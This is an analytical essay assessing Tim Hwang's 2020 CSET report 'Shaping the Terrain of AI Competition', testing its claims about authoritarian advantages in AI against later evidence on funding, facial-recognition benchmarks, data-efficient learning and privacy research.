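# Tim Hwang's "Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition"

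## What does the report propose, and how is it meant to work?

*Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition* (2020) is a policy report by Tim Hwang on competition in artificial intelligence (AI) between democracies and authoritarian states, especially the United States and China. It focuses on machine learning (ML), the branch of AI in which a system improves at a task by processing data. Hwang argues that ML, as it stood in 2020, favoured authoritarian states. He proposes that the United States respond with a "terrain strategy" of funding research that changes the technology itself.

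The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which published the report, is a research organisation at Georgetown University. It opened in January 2019 to study how new technologies affect security, and planned to spend its first two years on AI and advanced computing. Hwang, a lawyer by training, was a research fellow there. According to CSET, he had earlier led Google's global public policy work on AI and directed the Harvard-MIT Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a philanthropic project.

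Hwang wrote when many people in Washington feared that China would overtake the United States in AI. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had built a program that beat the world champion at the board game Go, and the Belfer Center at Harvard compared the shock in China to the shock Americans felt at the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Chinese cities and regions pledged billions of dollars, and by October 2018 China had 14 private AI companies worth at least $1 billion each. American commentators began to write about an arms race, and Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018.

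It was less clear whether China was about to take the lead. Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020) asked who was ahead and how to measure it in *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, a CSET brief published that January, and found no easy answer to either question. Hwang was also not enthusiastic about the arms-race view. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) had recommended a mix of competition and cooperation with China. The terrain strategy belongs to the competitive part of that mix.

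### Four inputs

Hwang explains machine learning with the example of a computer that learns to recognise cats. Engineers collect many photos, and people label the ones that show a cat. A learning algorithm then processes the photos and, through a great many calculations, infers rules that connect a cat's appearance with the label "cat". The result is a model, a piece of code that can find cats in new photos if the training went well.

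The example contains the four things an ML developer needs: training data (here the labelled photos), learning algorithms, computing power (compute) and talent (people who can set up the system and judge the result). For most ML in use in 2020, a developer who lacked any one of these would get a poor model or none. The cat classifier uses supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers, but other methods use the same four inputs.

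Hwang uses the inputs to predict who will do well. A business that runs an online community for cat lovers already has cat photos, while its rivals must buy them or hire photographers. A newcomer with an experienced ML team may beat an established cat-photo company that cannot recruit specialists. He adds that good marketing or better software practice can prove these predictions wrong.

Hwang then applies his analysis of businesses to governments. A state has a structural advantage if its edge comes from its form of government rather than its spending or skill. Hwang says authoritarian states have easier access to data, can deploy systems without public consent, and have a stronger motive to invest because ML helps them watch and control their populations. Of these advantages, only access to data follows directly from the four inputs. The power to deploy matters mostly after a model is built,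 although early deployment also yields new data. The motive concerns how much a regime is willing to spend.

### The terrain strategy

Stated exactly, the proposal is that the United States should exploit the malleability of AI and steer research in directions that "provide structural advantages to itself and other democracies". In practice this means speeding up chosen areas within ML. Hwang picks three:

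- Research that reduces the amount of real-world data a model needs, so that easy access to data counts for less.
- Research on interpretability (how and why a model produces its outputs), fairness and privacy, so that ML systems can win public consent.
- Research that defeats surveillance, censorship and other uses of ML for social control, so that the technology is worth less to the regimes that want it for those purposes.

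Work on data and public consent would reduce disadvantages that democracies face. Work against the use of ML for social control would remove a benefit for authoritarian states, and Hwang hopes they would then invest less in ML overall.

The usual proposals in Washington at the time were larger research budgets, tax breaks for companies, simpler government funding for firms outside the defence industry, and recruitment of talent from abroad. Hwang expects these to help but objects that they treat AI as "a broad, undifferentiated category". They add resources everywhere and leave the structural disadvantages unchanged.

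Hwang's own account weakens that complaint, because it allows an abundance of one input to make up for a shortage of another, as when the newcomer with the better team beats the company with more photos. A large enough lead in talent or compute might therefore outweigh a disadvantage in data. The usual remedies fall short only if the structural disadvantages are too large for money and recruitment to offset, and Hwang doesn't estimate how large they are.

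Hwang is much more critical of another remedy, weakening privacy protections so that companies and the state can get more data. He sees Executive Order 13859 of February 2019 as a step in this direction, since it lowered barriers to data about citizens to supply training data for AI. Such reforms are slow and expensive, he writes, and they give up part of what democracies are competing to protect. He has the same objection to deploying ML systems without public assent. Much of the terrain strategy's appeal is that models that need less data remove some of the pressure to trade privacy for performance.

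### The argument for steering research

All this depends on whether a government can change the direction of ML. Hwang starts by observing that ML is a family of techniques, each with its own strengths and weaknesses. The cat classifier, for example, needs thousands of labelled photos, while DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. Since techniques differ in what they require, a shift from one to another can change who benefits.

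Hwang then claims that the direction of the field depends on what researchers choose to work on. He points to the 2010s, when few-shot learning (learning a new task from a handful of examples) made progress and adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a model misreads them) became a major research topic. The supply of trained people also grew, which made it harder for any one country to monopolize the talent. These developments show that ML was changing, but not that anyone was directing the change.

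Hwang's wording is also more careful than his conclusion requires. He writes that progress on a problem depends "in part" on researchers' decision to pursue it. In his own report, researchers had flocked to the problem of adversarial examples, with workshops and papers at all the main conferences, yet he still saw no general defence in prospect. A government that pays researchers to work on a problem may therefore wait years without getting a breakthrough.

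Hwang also describes funding from states, companies and others as forces that push the field in different directions. He cites the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Project Apollo as precedents for a government that advances research in the national interest. Apollo is a poor guide to AI because the government was the customer for the moon landings and paid for them, whereas in AI it is one funder among many and far from the largest.

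The remaining empirical premise is that markets neglect some areas of ML research. Companies such as Google and Facebook invested in ML largely because it let them build products from the huge datasets they already owned. Their laboratories therefore tended to assume plentiful data and had little reason to prioritize methods that work without it. Hwang concludes that government should fund the neglected research that matters to democracies.

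### The gap-filling rule

The conclusion also serves as a test for public funding. A line of research qualifies if it matters to the nation and private firms underfund it. Where private investment is sufficient, government can leave the direction of research to the market. Hwang takes this rule from Vannevar Bush, whose 1945 report *Science—the Endless Frontier* inspired the creation of the NSF. Bush wanted active government support for areas of science where "the public interest is acute" but private funding would fall short. Citing Bush lets Hwang present the terrain strategy as a new application of an old American practice.

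Hwang's three research areas do not pass the test equally well. The case is clearest for methods that need less data, although the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, already had a programme on them. For interpretability, fairness and privacy, Hwang acknowledges that commercial interest and public pressure were already bringing in resources. He finds that nobody was organising this work towards a geopolitical goal, which is a gap in coordination more than in funding.

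Hwang goes further on attacks against ML systems, allowing that there may be no serious underinvestment in the basic research. The neglected step is turning a laboratory finding into a tool that a citizen under surveillance could use, which companies have little reason to pay for. So the rule, applied strictly, supports three different jobs for government: funding research, coordinating it, and turning it into products.

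### Public and private money

American industry probably outspent the federal government on AI research and development by at least six to one in 2020, the year of Hwang's report. Businesses carried out $20.6 billion of this work that year, $18.6 billion of it with their own money, according to *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*, a table from the business survey that the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics runs with the Census Bureau. There is no comparable federal total for 2020. NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal research in computing and networking, began counting AI spending with the fiscal 2020 budget request, in response to the executive order that Hwang criticises, but at first left out defence. Its fiscal 2023 report was the first to include all unclassified defence programmes, according to Federal Budget IQ's *R&D in IT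 and Artificial Intelligence*. The federal total for 2023 was $3.1 billion, about a sixth of what companies spent from their own funds in 2020.

The ratio has since grown. NCSES estimated that companies' own spending on AI research and development rose to $33.4 billion in 2022. Its *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference* gives a figure of $62.4 billion for 2023, twenty times the federal total for that fiscal year. The business figures are uncertain because more than half of each AI estimate comes from statistical adjustment for missing answers. Some companies also changed how they reported research in 2023, and NCSES cautions against close comparison with earlier years. But the change lowered reported research spending overall, so it is unlikely to explain the jump in AI spending.

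Federal spending has risen more slowly and may now be falling. NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) gives about $3.9 billion for fiscal 2024, an estimated $4.2 billion for 2025, and $2.8 billion in the president's request for 2026, a cut of a third. Agencies tend to spend more than the request, so the actual cut may be smaller.

Government spending looks even smaller by broader measures, though these include much besides research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports $20.4 billion of federal AI contracts and grants over the twelve years to 2024, compared with $285.9 billion of private investment in the United States in 2025 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together forecast about $650 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650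 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026).

These figures don't rule out Hwang's plan to steer ML, because funding meant to fill gaps need not match industry's total spending. It should be compared with what companies spend on the neglected topics. NCSES estimates that in 2023, across all fields, companies put 80 percent of their self-funded domestic R&D spending into development and about 6 percent into basic research. If AI followed the same pattern, which is a guess, companies would have spent some $3.6 billion on basic AI research, close to the whole federal AI budget. Federal money also pays for applied work, so the two amounts for basic research would not be equal, but the gap would be much smaller than twenty to one.

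On this view, small sums can matter. The NSF-led National AI Research Institutes, a network of research centres, received $118.5 million in fiscal 2023, according to NITRD. That is about one five-hundredth of what companies spent on AI research and development that year, but it could pay for a large share of the work in a subfield that companies ignore. NITRD now describes the government's role in similar terms, saying that federal AI research "intentionally complements industry investments".

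The reply supports a modest version of the premise, that public money can enlarge a neglected subfield. It gives less support to the idea that a government can shape the terrain as a whole. Researchers and compute are two of Hwang's four inputs, and industry bids up the price of both, so a grant buys less than it would in a field with less industry demand. More seriously, the gap-filling rule leaves every well-funded direction to the market. If companies spend tens of billions of dollars on systems that favor whoever has the most data, spending a few hundred million on methods that need less data may produce good research without changing who has the advantage.

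Spending more federal money on AI doesn't amount to steering its development either. In 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research, even as overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). The pledge, which covers research awards, scientific datasets and facilities, is mainly a plan to use AI more widely in government-backed science. A laboratory could spend its share without changing how ML works.

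## Do authoritarian states have a built-in advantage in AI?

The terrain strategy makes sense only if democracies really do start at a disadvantage in data, deployment and motive, as Hwang believes.

Hwang claims only that authoritarian states have an edge "all else being equal", and he doesn't think the edge determines who wins. Some of their surveillance projects have worked much less well than commentators supposed. Citizens find ways around surveillance even where the law doesn't protect them, and bureaucratic politics can stop a government from using an advanced system well. Hwang's main evidence for this edge is a single example, facial recognition.

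### The facial-recognition case

SenseTime, a Chinese company that builds facial-recognition models, worked with the government on surveillance. According to Hwang, this kind of work gave companies large collections of faces to train on and a chance to test their systems at scale, without public consent.

American companies faced more resistance. Academics showed that some facial recognition systems were biased by gender and race, and journalists exposed how start-ups had gathered their photos. Campaigners won bans in several cities, Google's leadership backed a moratorium, and Congress considered requiring consent before companies could collect or share face data. Citizens of a democracy can also sue to stop a deployment. Hwang concluded that Chinese companies would "likely continue to lead" in the technology for the foreseeable future.

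The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs public tests that can be used to check this forecast. Developers submit algorithms, and NIST scores them on two tasks. In the 1:1 test, an algorithm decides whether two photos show the same person. In the 1:N test, it searches for one face in a gallery that may hold millions of photos, which is closer to what a surveillance system does.

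Chinese developers were clearly strong when the forecast appeared. They held seven of the top ten places in the 1:1 test in August 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*, though one of the seven was the Beijing unit of Japan's Canon. The 1:N test was more open. The French company Idemia came first in March 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia’s facial recognition ranks first on NIST’s new 1:N leaderboard*, but SenseTime and another Chinese company, CloudWalk, had moved to the top by 2022, according to the site's *Top performing developers steady in updated NIST facial recognition 1:N test results*.

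In 2023 CloudWalk led four categories of the 1:N test and SenseTime led two, while Idemia and Japan's NEC also led categories. The differences in accuracy probably mattered little by then, since Idemia matched 99.88 percent of faces correctly in a gallery of 12 million, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*.

By 2026, Chinese developers no longer led NIST's 1:N facial recognition test. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in most of the scenarios, including every type of mugshot search, and that it had cut its errors on visa and border photos by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry. The announcement is promotional, but the results it cites are NIST's. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reports that an American newcomer,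 TrueSight Laboratories, placed high on the leaderboard in September. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reports that the gaps between developers were also narrowing.

The forecast held up reasonably well for about three years and then failed, at least on accuracy. The tests could be missing a strong Chinese system, because companies choose whether to enter. They also rely largely on mugshots, visa photos and border photos, whereas the Chinese police's special resource is street video. Chinese companies could still lead in sales or in the number of cameras they run. But an advantage built into the form of government should have lasted longer.

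QazSmartVision.AI, a start-up in Kazakhstan, scored highest in four categories of the 1:1 test in October 2024, according to Biometric Update's *QazSmartVision shows out in NIST face biometrics image quality testing*. Kazakhstan is authoritarian too, but it has only about 20 million people, so developing an accurate algorithm evidently doesn't require a huge population under surveillance.

### Does government data help?

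The best evidence for the data argument comes from *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), by the economists Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman. The paper examines whether Chinese facial-recognition companies produced more commercial software after the police gave them access to surveillance data.

It wasn't obvious in advance whether police contracts would help or hinder a company's commercial work. A company that analyses camera footage for the police can train an algorithm on the footage and then adapt the algorithm for shops. But the contract also occupies engineers who might otherwise have built commercial products.

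Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for their work with public security agencies. They called a security contract "data-rich" if the agency's prefecture, a large unit of local government, had more surveillance cameras per person than the median at the time, and "data-scarce" otherwise. They compared how much software each company registered with the government before and after its first contract.

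This design deals with an awkward problem. Any government contract brings money, experience and connections, so a company might grow after winning one even if the data were worthless. The authors therefore compared companies that had all won security contracts:

*effect of richer data = growth in output after a data-rich contract − growth in output after a data-scarce contract*

One year after the contract, the companies with richer data had released about 1.0 more commercial products than expected from the comparison. After three years the difference was about 1.9 products, or 20.2 percent of their output before the contract. They also produced 2.9 more products for government, an increase of 51.9 percent. Government work hadn't crowded out commercial work. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang says this is because companies can use the same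 algorithm for both.

Companies with data-rich contracts were older and better funded, but their output had not been growing faster before the contract, which suggests that age and funding don't explain the result. The effect also remained when the authors left out contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, and when they left out companies whose first contract came from their home province, where political connections would help most.

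I would not read too much into the size of the effect.

Companies with data-scarce contracts also increased their output, by about 5.8 commercial products over the three years, so richer data added roughly a third to the increase that came with any security contract. Money and experience may account for much of that shared increase, though data-scarce contracts supply some data too. The study counts products and doesn't measure their quality, although output of video software, which needs the most data, also rose.

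The larger problem for Hwang's argument is that every company in the study is Chinese. The results show that government data helps companies, but not that autocracies supply more of it or gain more from it. Beraja and colleagues leave open whether surveillance states have a comparative advantage in AI. They also note that democracies hold valuable data, and mention a contract between Britain's National Health Service and Amazon for AI medical services.

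CSET's *Messier than Oil*, also from 2020, is more sceptical about a general data advantage. It focuses on military AI and mainly argues that comparing how much raw data two countries produce is of little use. Data becomes useful for a particular application once someone has stored, cleaned and labelled it, and the country that does this first has the advantage in that application. China's access to commercial data is unlikely to help its armed forces much, because military systems need data from the environments they operate in. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a newsletter article, gives the example that civilian traffic data would teach a self-driving tank nothing useful about driving across a cratered battlefield.

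Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Hwang, who says explicitly that the authoritarian advantage is easier access to data, not a larger total amount. The point about applications does apply to his argument. Police footage helps a company make products for shops because both tasks involve recognising faces. When the tasks differ, easy access to data for one may help very little with the other.

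The language models that have dominated AI since 2022 weaken the data argument further. They are trained first on text from the public internet, which American companies can collect about as easily as Chinese ones, and footage from police cameras adds almost nothing to it.

### Deployment without consent

Hwang thinks a country that can impose a technology on its public not only gets new data but also sees the economic gains sooner. Democracies have to wait for a hesitant public, and their specialists may refuse to build some systems.

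China's central government sets targets for AI adoption. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, calls for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Measured adoption, however, doesn't track whether a country is a democracy or an autocracy.

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates the share of working-age people who used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates, an authoritarian state, came first with 64 percent. Singapore, where one party has governed since independence, followed with 61 percent. But democracies came next, with Norway at 46 percent and Ireland and France at about 44. The United States had 28 percent and China about 16.

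The Chinese figure is doubtful, since Microsoft estimates it from the use of its own products and adjusts for the rest of the market. The China Internet Network Information Center, a government body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population. By that count, China may be ahead of the United States but is still well behind Norway. Wealth, small size and good digital services seem to explain the high use of AI in the leading countries at least as well as government power to compel it.

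Most of this use is also voluntary. People use chatbots because they find them useful, so a government gains little from being able to force people to use them. Compulsion matters more for systems that many citizens would reject, such as facial recognition in the street. Authoritarian states do have an advantage there, but it covers a much smaller part of AI than Hwang's general claim suggests.

### The incentive to invest

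Finally, Hwang argues that authoritarian governments may have a stronger motive to invest in better ML because it may help protect the regime, while democracies have many competing priorities and may struggle to match the investment.

There is good evidence for the motive. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined records of unrest across China with records of government purchases. They found that local unrest led the government to buy more facial-recognition AI, and that these purchases helped suppress unrest. They argue that autocracy and innovation can reinforce each other in this way if the technology strengthens the ruler and the ruler's demand also stimulates innovation in other applications.

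That is close to what Hwang expected, and it answers the objection that spending on surveillance is simply a waste for the wider economy. Such spending may still be an inefficient way to advance AI. In *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (2021), an earlier version of the study of police contracts, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman warned that a surveillance state's demand can distort innovation and draw resources away from other work, even while it promotes growth.

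The motive has not produced greater investment overall. According to Stanford HAI's latest index, private AI investment in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and 23 times as much in the United States.

Private investment totals overstate the American lead over China because they leave out the Chinese government's guidance funds, which invest public money in favoured industries. They also leave out much of what large companies in both countries spend on their own data centres, which in the United States is an enormous amount. Even if Chinese state investment were ten times China's private total, the two together would still be less than half of private investment in the United States.

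Hwang compared only the motives of governments, but the strongest motive in the American system is corporate profit. Companies expect to make a great deal of money from AI, and they have invested more in it than any government has for the sake of social control.

### Does autocracy hold AI back?

Some writers think authoritarian government is a disadvantage in AI. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that autocrats lack the feedback that democratic leaders get from elections, open debate and a free press. People who fear the government hide what they think, so the data about them is misleading. A model trained on that data may confirm what officials already believe, and decisions based on the model then produce more misleading data. A ruler who trusts the model could become both more confident and more mistaken.

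In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) disputed the claim that regulating AI in the United States would let China take the lead. They argued that Chinese language models lagged behind American ones and relied heavily on foreign research. The obstacles to catching up included censorship, since a chatbot that can say anything is a political risk for its maker, and American restrictions on chip exports.

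Chinese companies have since done better than that account suggests. In late 2026 the strongest public models are American, but the best Chinese models are only some months behind, and they are the best models with weights that anyone can download. Censorship has not prevented China from building excellent models. A model can be very good at mathematics and programming while avoiding questions about the Communist Party. Censorship may have slowed the work somewhat, though the chip restrictions make it hard to tell how much of the remaining gap is due to politics.

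The small gap is weak evidence for or against the argument in *Spirals of Delusion*, which is about how rulers use AI, because a government could have a first-rate model and still feed it bad information.

China has a huge population, a large technology industry and many trained researchers. Any of these could explain its success in AI, so that success does not show that autocracy helps. Russia and Iran are also authoritarian, and neither has models of comparable quality.

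### How well do the three reasons hold up?

The data argument is sound for applications where the state holds the best data and shares it with companies. It does not extend to ML as a whole, and even in facial recognition the data advantage did not produce a lasting lead.

Authoritarian states can deploy AI without citizens' consent. This gives them an advantage with surveillance and other systems that citizens would resist, but there is little sign that it matters for products people want.

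The incentive argument is the weakest as a prediction. Authoritarian governments want AI for social control, and this stimulates some innovation, but the desire for profit has drawn far more money into AI in the United States.

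## Would the recommended research favour democracies?

Authoritarian states have an edge in surveillance and a few other applications. Research that removed this edge could be worth funding even if autocracies have no general advantage in AI. Whether it would help democracies in particular depends on how the techniques work and who else can use them.

### Learning from less data

Hwang recommends research into few-shot learning, simulation learning and self-play to reduce the need for real-world data. Few-shot learning needs only a handful of examples. Simulation learning takes its data from a virtual environment. For example, engineers can teach a virtual robot arm to grasp virtual objects and then transfer the skill to a real arm, which avoids the expense of buying a bank of real arms for practice. In self-play, a system improves by competing against copies of itself.

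Hwang's best example of self-play is the step from AlphaGo to AlphaZero. AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its designers first trained a neural network to predict the moves of strong human players, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games (Silver 2016). The network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself.

AlphaZero used no human games at all. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) started with the rules and a network with random settings. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move (*p*) and a prediction of the final result (*v*). A search guided by the network then runs 800 simulations from the position and arrives at improved move probabilities (*π*). The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends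 with a result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

*loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²*

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search. The third keeps the network's parameters, *θ*, from growing too large. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to learn from.

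Training AlphaZero took far more computing than training AlphaGo. AlphaGo's networks trained on 50 graphics chips for about 29 days, or roughly 35,000 chip-hours. AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go in 34 hours on 5,000 of Google's own AI chips, or 170,000 chip-hours, and used another 64 chips to train the network. The chips were different, so the ratio of five to one is only a rough guide. AlphaGo generated more games of self-play, over 30 million for one of its networks, but it chose those moves without a search, while AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move.

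Some of AlphaZero's extra computing made it stronger, rather than just making up for the lack of human games. AlphaZero needed only eight hours, less than a quarter of its training, to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

Hwang warns that simulation and self-play reduce the need to collect data but require powerful computers, so he wants universities and companies in democracies to have affordable access to such computers. He also expects the methods to bring only "narrow parity", or equality with authoritarian rivals in the applications where they work. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can generate perfect practice games. But a drone trained in a virtual world without wind may fly badly on a windy day, and human emotions and group behaviour are even harder to simulate.

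Developers want real data even in robotics, where simulation is most promising. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) says that local governments in China have helped to set up laboratories where human operators produce training data for robots. A democracy could build such laboratories too, since they don't depend on watching the public.

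### Few-shot learning and big models

A major advance in few-shot learning came in May 2020, the month before Hwang's report. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) presented GPT-3, a language model from the American company OpenAI. Earlier models typically needed thousands of labelled examples or more to do well on a new task. GPT-3 could often do so with 10 to 100 examples in the prompt and no further training. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 64.3 percent without examples and 71.2 percent with them, ahead of systems trained specially for the test. On some other tests it was well behind such systems.

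GPT-3 needed little data for each task because it had already trained on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of general text, mostly from the web. Brown and colleagues compared eight models of different sizes, all trained on the same number of tokens, and found that larger models generally made better use of the examples they were given. The comparison shows the benefit of size, which requires more compute, but not the effect of more text alone.

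This only partly serves the terrain strategy. A small company in a democracy can adapt a model like GPT-3 to a new task without a large dataset, but someone has to train the model first, and the main obstacle is the cost of the computers.

The episode also weakens the case for public money under the gap-filling rule, that government should fund important research companies neglect. Hwang expected companies with plentiful data to have little interest in methods for doing without it. Yet OpenAI, a private company, produced both GPT-3 and the work he cites on moving robot skills from simulation to reality, and a laboratory owned by Google produced AlphaZero. Companies had a good commercial reason to do this research, because labelled data is expensive and many tasks have no large dataset.

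Long-term research may still be lacking. Chan says American universities lack the computing resources of companies, which tend to concentrate on improvements that produce results sooner. A grant for research on simulation or self-play would achieve little without computers to run it on.

### Published methods help every state

Chinese researchers have also worked on learning without human examples. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model trained to reason through problems. DeepSeek first built R1-Zero, which learned without worked solutions written by people. The updated survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that R1-Zero attempted problems and received rewards when an automatic check found the answer correct and the format right.

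DeepSeek wanted to avoid human examples because they took so long to gather, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Access to police footage would not have solved that problem. DeepSeek still added some data designed by people for the final R1, because R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages. That data also improved performance.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the human-written problems as well. The team came from Tsinghua University, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Pennsylvania State University. In their system, one language model invents small programming tasks and then tries to solve them, while a computer runs the code to check the answers. The model's reward for inventing a task depends on *r*, its average success rate at solving it:

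*reward = 1 − r if r is between 0 and 1; reward = 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1*

Impossible and trivial tasks receive no reward, and tasks that the model only occasionally solves receive the most. The system beat earlier models that had learned from human-written problems by an average of 1.8 points on tests of mathematics and programming. "Zero" refers only to this last stage of training, because the method starts with a language model that has already learned from much human text. The method also works better with bigger models, with a gain of 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion.

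Zhao and colleagues compare their approach to AlphaZero, whose designers worked in London and published their method. Such publication is a serious problem for a strategy that relies on open research, because if the United States pays for methods that need less data and researchers publish them, China can use them too. Ideas also spread in other ways. Chan describes how Chinese companies release model weights with detailed technical reports, and how some have trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation.

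The terrain strategy can still work if the new methods make extra data less valuable. Suppose a task requires a million labelled images, and an authoritarian state can get them all while a democracy can get only 100,000. A new method that needs just 50,000 images lets both build a good system, and the authoritarian state's extra 900,000 images no longer matter much. But if the method instead makes each image ten times as useful, and performance keeps improving with more data, the authoritarian state stays ahead. Hwang assumes the first kind of progress, but a research programme is not guaranteed to produce it.

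Using compute in place of data suits the United States at present. Chan reports that export controls and a shortage of capital limit Chinese laboratories' computing power. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese companies have responded by making their models more efficient, for example by activating only part of a model for each piece of text. America's advantage comes from chips and money, so a rich autocracy with good access to chips would benefit too.

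### Winning public consent

The second research area deals with reasons citizens might reject ML. Researchers often can't explain how a model reaches its outputs, and models can learn to discriminate. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon's tool for sorting job applications had marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The tool had learned from past hiring, in which men predominated. Training also usually requires a company or government to gather personal data in one place, and it may then use that data for other purposes.

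The more ambitious interpretability work tries to express a model's inner process in terms a non-expert can use. Fairness research turns ideas of equal treatment into mathematical conditions that a model should satisfy.

Privacy-preserving ML includes several techniques. Homomorphic encryption lets developers train a model on data that stays encrypted. In federated learning, people's data remains on their own devices, each device does part of the training, and developers combine the results. Differential privacy adds random noise so that the outcome reveals very little about any one person.

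Besides quicker acceptance at home, Hwang expected consumers to start demanding these features. Foreign companies that lacked them would then find it harder to sell in democratic markets and have to spend money to catch up.

Hwang saw more need here for coordination than for money. The case for funding looked stronger in May 2025, when Barez, Friend and colleagues argued in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* that mainstream ML research still gave these safeguards limited attention. They measured attention crudely, by counting keywords in conference papers, but the safeguards do have technical problems. Differential privacy reduces accuracy, and methods for explaining models don't scale well to the largest ones.

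Americans are warier of AI than people in China. In Edelman's 2025 Trust Barometer, an international survey, 72 percent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. This fits the picture of a hesitant democratic public, but it doesn't show that better explanations or stronger privacy would make Americans more trusting. Optimism about economic growth, or caution about what to tell a pollster, could raise the Chinese figure, and neither has anything to do with interpretability.

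In November 2026 American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which relies on a count by CNBC. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). None of the research Hwang recommends would make data centres more acceptable, because work such as making models more interpretable does not address these objections.

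The votes also show a conflict between two parts of the terrain strategy. Methods that replace data with compute need more data centres, which also require consent in a democracy. Research into these methods may therefore reduce disputes about privacy but add to disputes about electricity and water.

The barrier against foreign rivals has not appeared so far. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Chan notes that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Developers like these models because they perform well at little or no cost. Chinese models have continued to spread even though investigators, including a US government centre, have found that they lag behind American ones in basic safety features.

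Some buyers may even choose Chinese models for privacy. A company can download an open model and run it on its own computers without sending customer data to anyone. Barez and colleagues praise local models because they make privacy the default. Hwang expected demand for privacy to favour companies from democracies, but Chinese companies have met part of that demand by giving their models away.

### Making surveillance less reliable

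The third area would exploit the weaknesses of ML in systems that governments use for social control. Adversarial examples can fool a model, and corrupted training data can build errors into it. A surveillance system with these weaknesses might miss a dissident or flag a loyal official, and a censorship system might let banned news through.

The basic research already had strong support, so Hwang suggests two other ways democratic governments can help. They can publicise these failures, so that authoritarian regimes lose confidence in what they are buying, and they can help turn research findings into tools that ordinary citizens can use. Even if this didn't persuade those regimes to invest less in ML, it might make them spend more on protecting their systems.

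Hwang admits that the same techniques can damage useful systems. A method that stops a camera from recognising a dissident may also stop a medical system from recognising a cancerous cell. He proposes aiming the tools at particular uses of surveillance, but he can't prevent others from adapting them.

Fawkes, a program released in July 2020, shows how hard it is to make such a tool last. It slightly alters people's photos before they post them online, which is meant to stop facial-recognition models trained on those photos from identifying the people later. It had half a million downloads by April 2021. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on photos of celebrities and found that neither gave lasting protection.

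The protection is weak because a photo's owner can't change it once someone has copied the photo from the web, while the builder of a facial-recognition system can wait for a better model. A model published in March 2021 already defeated Fawkes. A builder who didn't want to wait could use the public tools to make altered photos and train a model to resist them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that such tools may leave people worse off by persuading them to post photos they would otherwise have kept private. They conclude that the public's only hope is legislation, but that is of little use to people whose government wants the surveillance.

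These results don't cover attempts to avoid recognition in person. Citizens can have the advantage there, because the camera's operator has to commit to a system first and citizens can then adapt to it. But the police can keep the footage and analyse it again with a later model. The police can also punish people for hiding their faces, and a technical tool can't protect them from that.

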